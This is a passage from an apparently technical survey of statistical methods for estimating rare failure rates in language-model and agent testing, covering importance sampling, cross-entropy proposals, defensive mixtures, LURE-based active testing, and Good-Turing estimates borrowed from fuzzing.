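Kim and colleagues give P(x)f(x)/μ as the best proposal in general, but it is best only when each prompt either always fails or never fails. If every prompt has some chance of failing, this proposal has a variance of μ − μ², the same as random sampling. It rarely samples the prompts that seldom fail, so those prompts get very large weights when they do fail. If 1% of prompts always fail and the rest each fail 1% of the time, the square-root version, proportional to P(x)√f(x), has 41% lower variance than random sampling. The difference matters less in Kim and colleagues' experiments, because majority voting pushes most failure probabilities towards 0 or 1.

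### Learning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

Kim and colleagues approximate the best proposal with the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s. They applied it to the maths templates described earlier, in which failures concentrate on a few slot values. The reference distribution makes every version of a template equally likely. The method works as follows:

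1. Start with a proposal that makes all the values of each slot equally likely.
2. Draw N versions from the current proposal, test them and keep the failures.
3. For each slot value, add up the importance weights of the failures that contain it, and divide by the total weight of all the failures. This estimates the value's share of all failures under the reference distribution.
4. Move each slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares. If the round found no failures, leave them unchanged.
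5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the learned proposal with the reference distribution, so that a share λ of the final draws comes from P.
7. Draw the final sample, test it and calculate the weighted estimate with a 99% confidence interval.

Step 3 needs the weights because later rounds draw some values far more often than others. Without them, the method would treat values as linked to failure just because it had drawn them more often.

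Step 6 creates a defensive mixture, an idea that Tim Hesterberg published in 1995. The final proposal, (1 − λ)Q + λP, is never less than λP, so the support condition holds and no weight can exceed 1/λ. Kim and colleagues tried λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which cap the weights at 10, 3.3 and 2.

The method learns a distribution for each slot separately. If a model fails when the first slot is A and the second is B, and also when they are C and D, the proposal will favour all four values. Many tests will then pair A with D or C with B, where the model may never fail.

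The small steps limit how far the proposal can move. After ten rounds, each slot still keeps 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its starting distribution. The gain can still be large if the failures are very concentrated. With 16 votes, nearly all of Gemini's failures on the fruit-harvest template involve the same multiplication, 35 × 43. This pair of values occurs in only one version in 540, but the learned proposal will draw it about 45% of the time if every round finds failures. (The 81% share given earlier for a field area of 35 matches a run with fewer votes.)

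### How much the learned proposal saves

Kim and colleagues define the gain as the number of tests that random sampling needs, divided by the number that importance sampling needs, for a confidence interval of the same width. These are some of the results with λ at 0.1:

| Model and problem | 4 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fish and remoras | 3.68 | 6.50 | 16.41 |
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 1.06 | 2.75 | 156.22 |
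| Gemini, popcorn | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gain of 156 is an outlier. Among the 17 combinations of model and template, each with the most votes tried for it, the next largest gain is 17 and the median is 4.6. The gain is smallest where failures are common and spread out, as on the popcorn problem. Kim and colleagues count a test as one inference however many votes it uses, so the larger gains with 16 votes don't mean those evaluations take less compute than evaluations with four.

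The estimates were precise enough to distinguish between models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On the remora problem with 16 votes, Qwen fails on 0.061% of versions and gpt-oss on 0.025%.

These gains probably overstate what a tester would get in practice. For each setting, Kim and colleagues drew 100 separate samples and checked whether each sample's confidence interval contained a reference value from a billion resampled tests. They calculated gains only for settings in which at least 98 of the 100 intervals did, then took the best of those settings. The coverage of about 99% therefore follows from how they selected the settings, and doesn't show that the method's intervals are generally reliable. A tester with a new model has no reference value, so they can't tell which settings would pass.

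The gains also assume that tests from the learning rounds count towards the final estimate. Counting them is valid if the tester weights each test according to the proposal it came from. A tester who uses only fresh tests for the final estimate could need up to twice as many tests.

The method also needs some failures to learn from. For nine combinations of model and template, Kim and colleagues found no failures in about 100,000 versions, and they left those combinations out of the gains they reported. When there are no failures to learn from, step 4 changes nothing and the method is the same as random sampling. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, well above the five-nines level of 0.001%. At a rate of 0.001%, even their largest learning round, of 100,000 tests, would produce only one failure on average.

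### When the proposal misses a group of failures

A learned proposal favours the kinds of failure that the learning rounds found. In the pool, a first round of 1,000 random prompts finds all four groups only 2% of the time. Later rounds concentrate on the groups already found, so they are less likely to find the others.

Suppose the tester has found three groups and samples uniformly from the 330 prompts in those groups and along their borders. This breaks the support condition. With 1,000 tests, the estimate is about 0.150%, with a standard error of 0.005 percentage points. The true rate of 0.2% is almost ten standard errors away, but the tester would see no sign of a problem in the data.

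A defensive mixture makes the estimate unbiased again, but a typical run looks almost the same:

| Share of random draws (λ) | Chance of drawing a failure from the missed group | Estimate if none is drawn | Reported standard error if none is drawn | Actual standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.15% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.15% | 0.006 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 22% | 0.15% | 0.009 | 0.10 |

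Standard errors and deviations are in percentage points. With 10% random draws, 95% of runs give an estimate close to 0.15%. In the other 5%, a failure from the missed group appears with a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 1.15%. The estimates average to the true rate, but hardly any single run gives that rate. Their actual standard deviation is also larger than the 0.14 of simple random sampling, even though the reported standard error is usually far smaller. With 50% random draws, the estimate is more precise than with simple random sampling, but the reported error is still misleading in most runs.

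Testers often check importance weights with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few draws carry most of the weight, but here it doesn't reveal the missed group. If the tester draws only from the three groups and their borders, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is the full 1,000. With 10% random draws it is about 100, as it would be if the proposal covered all four groups. Calculated from the failures alone, it stays at its maximum until a failure from the missed group appears. Yang and colleagues warn that unobserved kinds of failure can make the true variance arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high.

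Their formula for the variance shows why:

(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of tests that fail under the proposal. D measures how unevenly the proposal favours different failures, and is zero if it makes all of them more likely by the same factor. With 10% random draws and one missed group, the first term in the brackets is 1.4 and the second is about 1,250. Nearly all of the second term comes from prompts that the tester will probably never draw.

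It would be safer to report failure rates separately for the suspect prompts and the rest of the pool. With 10% random draws, only about 100 of the 1,000 tests fall outside the suspect region. If all 100 pass, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate there is still about 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.05% would take about 6,000 random tests outside the region, all without a failure. The learned proposal can't reduce that number, because it contains no information about failures that nobody has found.

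### Learning from weaker agents

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling to test agents trained in simulators. One agent drove a racing car and another kept a humanoid body standing. The reference distribution covered starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the body's initial pose.

After training on about 300,000 episodes, the humanoid agent typically failed once in 110,000 episodes. A cross-entropy method that learned from this agent's own failures would have needed more episodes than the training did. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a failure predictor on existing data from the training run, in which earlier, weaker versions of the agent had failed more often.

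They then drew starting conditions from the reference distribution, accepted each with probability √f̂(x), where f̂ is the predicted chance of failure, and ran the agent only on the accepted ones. The weight of an accepted condition is the average acceptance probability divided by its own acceptance probability. This would also work for prompts. A tester with a log of real messages can draw from it at random and accept messages at different rates. The weights depend only on those rates, so the tester doesn't need to know how likely a user is to send a particular message, which nobody can calculate.

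The method improved on random testing much more at finding a failure than at estimating the failure rate. For the median agent, it found a first failure with 198 times fewer episodes in driving and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, it needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 in driving (about 14 times fewer), and 15,000 instead of 510,000 with the humanoid (about 34 times fewer). An accurate estimate requires testing every important kind of bad starting condition, while a single one is enough to find a failure.

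They also tried rerunning conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked well, but one humanoid agent never failed again under those conditions, although it still failed under others. Developers who test a language model only on its past failures could likewise miss the failures that remain.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates will often be too low if the predictor underrates some conditions and the sample is small. They suggest also running random tests, and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. It protects against missing common failures, but both methods would probably miss a rare group of failures that the predictor underrates.

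Engineers still combine failure predictors with importance sampling. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a fitted model to locate failure-prone starting conditions, then samples from a defensive mixture. The mixture caps the importance weights, which makes it possible to derive a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. Unlike an ordinary standard error, this bound accounts for failures the sample may have missed.

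### Rare inputs to small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to language models with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions and estimated how often the model's top prediction for the next word fragment would be a particular target. The true probabilities, measured using about four billion random inputs, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to produce most of the targets even once.

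They compared two proposal distributions. One adjusted the probability of each word fragment in the input separately, much as Kim and colleagues later adjusted slots. The other used a Metropolis-Hastings walk that took the whole input into account. The separate adjustments worked better on the smallest model. The walk worked better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of words.

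Both proposals did better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate into its tail. But before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton fitted a correction curve to the known probabilities, partly because many raw estimates were zero. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities can't fit such a curve.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the tester can calculate the ratios P/Q, which nobody can do for a system like CART. They also describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of each output is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers.

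*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) revisits this setting. For the rarest targets, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the target, so its estimate was zero. The extrapolation methods tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. The paper introduces a way of scoring estimates that still works when an estimate is zero, so these misses count against the method. It also covers a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a one-in-a-million chance could be split into six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance.

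### Rare outputs from a single prompt

Wu and Hilton held the model's behaviour fixed and varied the input. Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random choice of words leads to a failure, which is f(x) for one x in the notation above. Deployment risk is the average of f(x) over all the prompts users send, so a precise figure for one prompt doesn't give the prevalence.

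The weights are easier to obtain when sampling the model's answers, because a language model assigns a calculable probability to every text it might write. The proposal can be an altered copy of the model that fails more often. For each answer the copy writes, the tester divides the original model's probability by the copy's to get the weight. But this weight is a product over all the words in the answer, so small differences build up. If the original model's probability is 10% higher than the copy's at each of 50 words, those words multiply the weight by about 117.

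Angell and colleagues built such proposals from examples of the behaviour they wanted to measure. According to Yang and colleagues, this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20 for harmful outputs with probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied coding failures that safety training had made rare in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their method, ALE, compares the model at two stages of training, reverses the change between them and continues in that direction until the failure is common. A person or program then labels about 1,000 outputs. ALE uses the failures among them to estimate the failure rate at that setting and how fast the rate falls as the model returns to normal. It then extrapolates back to the normal model's failure rate, assuming that the logarithm of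 the rate changes linearly.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts, which were as low as a few in 100,000. These estimates came from the extrapolation. Reichherzer and colleagues also calculated importance sampling estimates from the same outputs, and some of these were far off. The table shows five of the 12 results for whole functions. The first column is the share of the target model's known failures whose program also appeared among the altered model's failures.

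| Known failures also seen in the altered model | Directly counted rate | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Importance sampling ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 2.9% | 1.16 | 1.02 |

The first row is a real case of the missed group in the running example. The importance sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. In the second row, one rare failure had a very large weight and made the estimate 11 times too high. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on all seven targets where the overlap was at least 90%, and worse on the other five. A tester can't use the overlap to choose between the two methods, because measuring it requires the failures from the direct count. Some of the direct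 counts are also small, and the one in the second row is based on only five failures.

Yang and colleagues reached much rarer events with Iterative Unalignment, which, as mentioned earlier, changes a model's weights to make an event more common. It uses a substitute signal that rises as the event becomes more likely, so it doesn't need an example of the event to start. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original and grows when the importance weights become too uneven.

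They tested it on 319 events with independently estimated probabilities, the rarest around 10⁻⁹, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. Most events were the appearance of a particular word fragment. For 60 such events on GPT-2 with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 outputs from the altered model were typically enough to estimate the probability within a factor of 15 in 95% of repeated runs. Each altered model first needed 38,400 outputs for training. Across both models' events in that range, the median reduction in compute compared with ordinary sampling was 5,670-fold, including training, for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

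The method is a poor choice for common events. It took about 59 times as much compute as ordinary sampling when the event was three ordinary words appearing in a set order, which had a probability of 0.26%. It also saved less compute when an event could happen in many ways, such as three words appearing in any order. Real failures are more like these varied events, and they may lack a good substitute signal. Yang and colleagues warn that if the signal misses some ways the event can happen, the penalty can't restore them to the learned distribution.

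Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model instead of using a separate proposal distribution. They use the model's internal values to identify partly written answers that seem more likely to end in failure, and periodically shift the sampling budget towards them. Their method requires no training, and they report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

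### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developers can test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries, and extend the trend to larger numbers. For example, if the largest probability were one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries, the trend would suggest one in 1,000 among 100,000 queries.

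They predicted the appearance of several kinds of unwanted behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This differs from estimating prevalence. One query in a billion that nearly always causes a failure hardly changes the average failure rate, but developers may still want to know that someone will eventually send it.

Jones and colleagues' method doesn't need a proposal distribution, so it can't go wrong by giving too little probability to a known kind of failure. But it depends on the trend continuing, and the trend can't be used to predict an isolated group of failures that has no milder versions among the tested queries.

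## Selecting prompts one at a time from a fixed pool

Often the prompts already exist, as in a benchmark or a log of customer requests, and the expensive part is running the system or paying an expert to judge the reply. The tester wants to avoid testing the same prompt twice and to use each result to choose the next prompt. Active testing allows both. At each step, every untested prompt must have some chance of selection, and the tester must record the chosen prompt's probability of selection.

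These probabilities are much easier to calculate than inclusion probabilities because each depends only on what has happened so far, which the tester knows.

### Weights for a rule that keeps changing

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, introduced the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. Suppose the tester runs M tests on a pool of N prompts. Let yₘ be 1 if test m fails and 0 if it passes, and let qₘ be the recorded probability for that test. The estimated prevalence is the average of vₘyₘ over the M tests, where

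vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

Before test m, N − m + 1 prompts remain, so a uniform draw would pick each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The product (N − m + 1)qₘ is how many times more likely the chosen prompt was than under a uniform draw, and its reciprocal is an importance weight. Subtracting 1 from the reciprocal gives the correction, which is zero for a uniform draw. The factor (N − M)/(N − m) shrinks the correction when the tests cover much of the pool. If the tester runs every prompt, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the pool's exact failure rate.

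To see why LURE is unbiased, consider a single step. The tester can estimate the total number of failures in the pool as

failures found before test m + yₘ/qₘ

The average of yₘ/qₘ over the prompts that test m might pick is the sum of q × y/q over the untested prompts, which equals the number of failures not yet found. Adding the failures already found gives the true total, however the tester used the earlier results. Each step's estimate is therefore unbiased, and so is any average of the M estimates with weights fixed in advance.

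A plain average would give early tests too much weight, because a failure found at the start also counts in every later step's "failures found". LURE weights step m in proportion to 1/((N − m)(N − m + 1)), which gives later steps slightly more weight and makes the average vₘ equal to 1 at every step.

A pool of four prompts is small enough to check by hand. Prompts A and B are neighbours and both fail, while C and D pass. The tester runs two tests and picks the first prompt uniformly at random. If that prompt fails, the tester picks its neighbour next with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. If it passes, the tester picks uniformly from the remaining three. The first test has a weight of 1. The second has a weight of 1/(3q), where q is the probability with which its prompt was picked, so a neighbour picked after a failure has a weight of 0.42.

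| First test | Second test | Probability | Share of tests that failed | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Neighbour, fails | 0.40 | 100% | 71% |
| Fails | Another prompt, passes | 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| Passes | Fails | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| Passes | Passes | 0.17 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 62% | 50% |

Farquhar and colleagues suggest a simple way to give every remaining prompt some chance of being picked. With a small probability, the tester picks uniformly at random from the remaining prompts, and otherwise uses any selection rule, such as searching near known failures.

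### Adaptive web sampling

Thompson (2006), in *Adaptive Web Sampling*, had already proposed such a search for surveys. At each step, with probability d, the surveyor follows a randomly chosen link from the units sampled so far to a new unit. Otherwise the surveyor draws at random from all the unsampled units. The probability of picking unit i is

qᵢ = d × (links leading to i)/(links leading to any unsampled unit) + (1 − d)/(number of unsampled units)

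If there are no links left to follow, the surveyor draws the next unit uniformly at random. The surveyor can also follow links from only some of the sampled units, such as the failures.

This design removes several obstacles to using adaptive cluster sampling on prompts. The tester can fix the total number of tests in advance and doesn't have to finish every network. Links can also run one way, so a prompt's neighbours could be the ten prompts nearest to it by embedding. But the neighbours still have to be in the pool, which rules out rewrites that a model generates during testing.

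At each step, Thompson estimates the total as the sum of the values observed so far plus yᵢ/qᵢ, as in the argument for LURE. The two methods differ only in how they average these step estimates, so LURE weights are valid for this design whenever d is below 1. Thompson then averages the resulting estimate over all the orders in which the surveyor could have drawn the same units. Computing this average exactly is practical only for samples of about ten, so for larger samples a computer simulates thousands of possible orders.

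Thompson tested the design on a map of 50 plots with very uneven numbers of ducks, sampling 20 plots with d set to 0.9. Drawing 13 or 14 of the 20 at random before following any links worked best, improving efficiency by 75% over a random sample of 20. With fewer than five random plots at the start, the surveyor knew too little about the rest of the map. These gains are for counts of birds. As in adaptive cluster sampling, yes-or-no failures benefit less from following neighbours.

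### What the weights do to a search near failures

Suppose a tester applies this rule to the pool of 100,000 prompts, with 1,000 tests, d at 0.8 and links only from failures. The search has found a failure, and 20 of its neighbours are untested. The next test picks each neighbour with probability 0.8/20 = 0.04, and each prompt elsewhere with probability of about 0.2/100,000, or 0.000002. The LURE weights are then:

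| Prompt tested | Weight near the start | Weight on the last test |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a known failure | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Random prompt elsewhere | 4.96 | 5.00 |

The estimate is the weighted total divided by 1,000. A neighbour that fails near the start adds 0.01/1,000, or one prompt in 100,000. It counts as only one prompt because the search was very likely to test it anyway. A neighbour that fails near the end adds even less. A failure from a random draw elsewhere adds 5/1,000, or 0.5 percentage points, so it counts as 500 prompts.

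Failures found by following neighbours therefore barely change the estimate, and its precision depends on the random fifth of the tests. If there were always untested neighbours to follow, about 200 of the 1,000 tests would be random. Those 200 would include no failures about two thirds of the time. The standard error would be about 0.32 percentage points however many failures the other 800 tests found, compared with 0.14 for 1,000 random tests.

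In this pool, it takes about 136 tests to finish a group and its border. No neighbours are then left, so every draw is random again, with a weight close to 1, until the next group is found. The standard error over a whole campaign is about 0.16, still slightly higher than with random testing.

The result is very different if the tester has a score that predicts failures across the whole pool before finding any. Suppose the score makes every prompt in the four groups and on their borders 50 times as likely to be drawn as any other prompt. The table compares the designs at about 1,000 tests each:

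| Design | Standard error (percentage points) | Average failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.14 | 2 |
| Adaptive cluster sampling, 850 initial prompts | 0.14 | 69 |
| Following neighbours, d = 0.8, LURE | 0.16 | 65 |
| Whole-pool score, LURE | 0.02 | 69 |
| Whole-pool score that misses one group, LURE | 0.08 | 54 |

The first whole-pool score finds about as many failures as following neighbours does, but its standard error is an eighth as large. Finding one group of failures gives the tester no information about the others, and most of the uncertainty comes from groups the search hasn't found. The score makes all four groups easier to find from the first test.

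Even a score that misses one group gives a better estimate on average than random testing, because that group still has roughly its normal chance of selection. As with a defensive mixture in importance sampling, the risk is that about 64% of campaigns would draw no failures from the missed group and would give an estimate of around 0.15%, with a reported error far too small.

### Where a whole-pool score can come from

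*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first model evaluation method based on LURE. The method uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict how badly the target model will do on each untested item. To estimate accuracy, it selects items with probability proportional to their predicted chance of an error, and it can retrain the surrogate as results come in.

The surrogate's predictions are never perfect, so it is safer to spread selection somewhat more evenly across items. For yes-or-no failures, the rule in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) amounts to choosing items in proportion to the square root of their predicted chance of failure. Uesato and colleagues had already derived the same square root for agents that fail only some of the time.

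Older models' results are another good source of predictions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, compiled the results of over 4,400 models on more than 21,500 questions. They use these results to learn a short list of numbers for each question, describing the abilities it requires. A similar list describes the new model's abilities, and they update it after each answer. They use the two lists to predict the new model's chance of success on every question in the bank.

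The estimate starts from the average prediction and uses the test results to correct it, so tests are most useful where the prediction is least certain. If p is the predicted chance of success, the ideal selection probability is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Uniform sampling needed up to five times as many questions as this method to give equally narrow confidence intervals.

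Those intervals are only approximately valid, and only when the number of tests is large. Wu and colleagues calculated a 95% interval using a simple guarantee that holds for any sample size. With 1,200 questions, it extended 157 percentage points either side of the estimate, so it included every possible value.

### When it beats random testing, and when it doesn't

Running a large surrogate over a whole pool and retraining it after every test would often use more resources than it saved. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoid the retraining in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* by putting a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then leaving it unchanged. They evaluated 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on four text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. With up to 400 labels, the squared error of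 the estimated loss was typically 32% lower than with uniform sampling, which would need nearly 50% more labels to match it. The small model also worked well as a surrogate for the large one.

The method did badly on the film reviews when the large model was its own surrogate, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to wrong labels. They inspected the 136 reviews on which the target model had the highest losses and found that 67% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared after they removed these reviews. Mislabelled reviews probably caused it because a confident surrogate gives them a low chance of selection, so when one is selected, its large, spurious loss also gets a large weight. A judge's mistakes could cause the same problem in red teaming. In the search near failures described above, wrongly flagging one acceptable reply in a random draw would add 0.5 percentage points to the estimated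 rate.

The choice of score also matters a great deal. In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false statements and compared nine selection rules for evaluating Llama 3.1 8B. The best rule had about 40% less error than random sampling, averaged over two medical benchmarks and one science benchmark. But seven of the nine did worse than random sampling. One of the seven simply favoured statements the model was unsure about, and its error was nearly twice that of random sampling overall and 4.5 times as large on one medical benchmark. The researchers blame this on the model's tendency to be confident when it is wrong.

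Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted LURE to the longer answers of models that write out their reasoning first, but it failed to beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. A better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty didn't help. They attribute the failure to the weights, because the surrogate often assigns a low chance of selection to questions that are hard for the target.

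Their alternative avoids weights for individual questions:

1. A smaller model answers every question ten times.
2. The tester sorts the questions into five groups by how much those answers disagree in meaning.
3. Groups with more disagreement get a larger share of the tests, following a rule that Jerzy Neyman devised for surveys.
4. Within each group, the tester picks questions uniformly. The estimate averages the groups' failure rates, weighted by the groups' sizes.

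Over 3,000 simulated evaluations per setting, this reduced the squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same precision, depending on the benchmark.

The method is reliable partly because it stays close to uniform sampling. Liu and colleagues add a constant of 0.75 to a measure of disagreement that can't exceed 0.5, so one group's sampling rate can be at most 1.25/0.75, or about 1.67, times another's, apart from rounding. This limits how much the weights vary, but it would hardly help with failures as rare as 0.2%, because even a perfect grouping would sample the failing prompts only 1.67 times as often as the rest.

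These experiments involved common failures, so they don't show whether a surrogate can predict rare ones. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, got between 20% and 41% of the benchmark questions wrong in the tests by Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues. Random sampling already finds plenty of failures at those rates, so even a very good score can't save many tests. A good score could save far more tests when failures are rare.

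### Using cheap predictions in the estimate

A tester with cheap predictions for the whole pool can also use them in the estimate itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues replace each observed result y with

y − λ(ŷ − p̂)

where ŷ is the cheap prediction for that item, p̂ is the average prediction over the pool, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment averages zero over the pool, so with a fixed λ it doesn't bias the estimate. If the predictions are good, the adjusted results vary less than the original ones.

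They tested this on numerical prediction and image classification, not on language models. With up to 500 labels, the adjusted version usually had lower error than both random sampling and ordinary LURE. On the two image datasets, ordinary LURE did worse than random sampling, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The adjusted version beat random sampling on both, except on one dataset with λ = 1, where it matched random sampling.

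The choice of λ matters more when failures are rare. Suppose a tester runs a model on all 100,000 prompts in the pool and an automated judge grades every reply, but experts can check only a random 1,000 replies. The judge catches 90% of the 200 failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, so it flags 180 real failures and 998 acceptable replies. The standard error is 0.14 percentage points without the adjustment. With λ at 1, it rises to 0.32 because the judge makes five times as many mistakes as there are failures. The best value of λ, about 0.15, reduces the standard error only to 0.13.

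The same judge is much more useful for choosing which replies to check. If the experts check 500 of the 1,178 flagged replies and 500 of the others, and the tester weights the results accordingly, the standard error falls to about 0.06. Most of the remaining error comes from the 20 failures the judge missed, which are scattered among nearly 99,000 unflagged replies.

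## Estimating what the search has not yet found

Besides prevalence, a tester may want to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. This probability can be low even when failures are common. For example, if a model fails on 5% of prompts but always makes the same mistake, the next test is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure once the tester has seen that mistake.

### The Good-Turing estimate

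Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts at random from the reference distribution. The model passes on 190 of them. On six it invents a citation, on two it reveals confidential instructions, on one it gives a wrong drug dose and on one it insults the user. The failure rate is 5%. Two kinds of failure appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

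f₁/n = 2/200 = 1%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were breaking German naval codes during the Second World War.

To see why it works, imagine that any one of the 200 tests had come last. It would have revealed a new kind of failure only if none of the other 199 tests showed that kind, which is true of two tests in 200. More formally, if a test shows kind i with probability pᵢ, the average value of f₁/n is

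Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly the chance that test n shows a kind not seen in the first n − 1 tests. The argument requires the tests to be independent draws with the same probabilities throughout.

The estimate is right on average but can be poor in a single sample. Suppose each of the four groups of failures in the pool of 100,000 prompts counts as one kind. After 1,000 random draws, 2.42 groups are still unseen on average, so the next draw has about a 0.12% chance of revealing a new one. The estimate also averages 0.12%. But in about a quarter of samples no group appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though those samples miss about 3.5 groups on average.

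### Counting paths through a program

Ecologists use this method to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, the automated generation of test inputs for software, by treating each test input as an animal and each program behaviour as a species.

Most fuzzing campaigns find few or no crashes, so Böhme instead counts paths, the routes that inputs take through the program's code. If no input has crashed yet, the first crash will be a new combination of path and outcome, even if an earlier input took the same path. The chance that the next input produces a new combination is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it crashes.

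For example, a fuzzer called AFL tested the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or one in 142,000. AFL could run that many inputs in about a minute and a half. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to one in 1.3 million, or a new path every 15 minutes. AFL displays only the time since the last new path, and a discovery rate calculated from that time can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

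The upper limit is useful only if the recorded behaviours are detailed enough. A tester who recorded only "crash" or "no crash" would have f₁ = 0 after any number of passes, so the estimated risk would be zero. Laplace's rule of succession, an older formula that Böhme also discusses, gives 1/(n + 2) in that case, or about 0.1% after 1,000 passes.

### When each discovery changes the search

AFL is a greybox fuzzer. It keeps any input that reaches new code as a seed and alters its seeds to make further inputs. A blackbox fuzzer never updates its seeds, so the probabilities pᵢ in the formula stay fixed. In a greybox campaign, each new seed makes similar behaviours easier to reach, so the pᵢ change. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

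Suppose a tester searching the pool of prompts follows up every failure until its group is complete, so that each group found appears 50 times in the sample. No kind of failure has been seen exactly once, so the estimate f₁/n is zero, even though the next random draw has a 0.12% chance of revealing a new group. Counting only the initial random draws removes this bias, as it does for prevalence estimates.

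By contrast, a search that avoids repeats can make the estimate too high. Some fuzzers choose a new path for every input, so each path appears once and f₁/n stays at 100% however little remains to be found. Böhme excludes these fuzzers from the framework. A red-teaming model instructed not to repeat itself, like the one in CART, would also push the estimate up.

To measure adaptive bias, Böhme ran ten 100-hour AFL campaigns on each of six programs. The measurements concern a related estimate, the total number of paths that the fuzzer could ever find:

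S + f₁²/(2f₂)

Here S is the number of paths found so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. After one minute, the estimated total ranged from 90% too low for one program to about seven times too high for another. The error fell to within 10% in the first 12 hours for four of the six programs, but took 48 hours for the other two. Böhme argues that adaptive bias fades because, as discoveries become rarer, the fuzzer adds fewer seeds and behaves more like a blackbox fuzzer.

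These figures make the estimate look better than it is. Nobody knew the true totals, so Böhme used each campaign's own estimate at 100 hours as the truth, which guarantees a measured error of zero at that point. For libxml2, which processes XML files, the average figures at 48 hours imply a total of about 9,900 paths, but those campaigns found 10,846 on average when Böhme let them run for 800 hours.

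Sudden breakthroughs also make estimation difficult. About six hours into the libjpeg-turbo campaign, the count seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 paths, but AFL then found many more and ended the week with 5,392. This can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a value that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it. Böhme compares the search before such a breakthrough to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

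Böhme checked f₁/n itself only by comparing repeated campaigns on the same program. The campaigns gave estimates of the same order of magnitude, but they would also have agreed if they shared a blind spot.

### A proposal to borrow from adaptive cluster sampling

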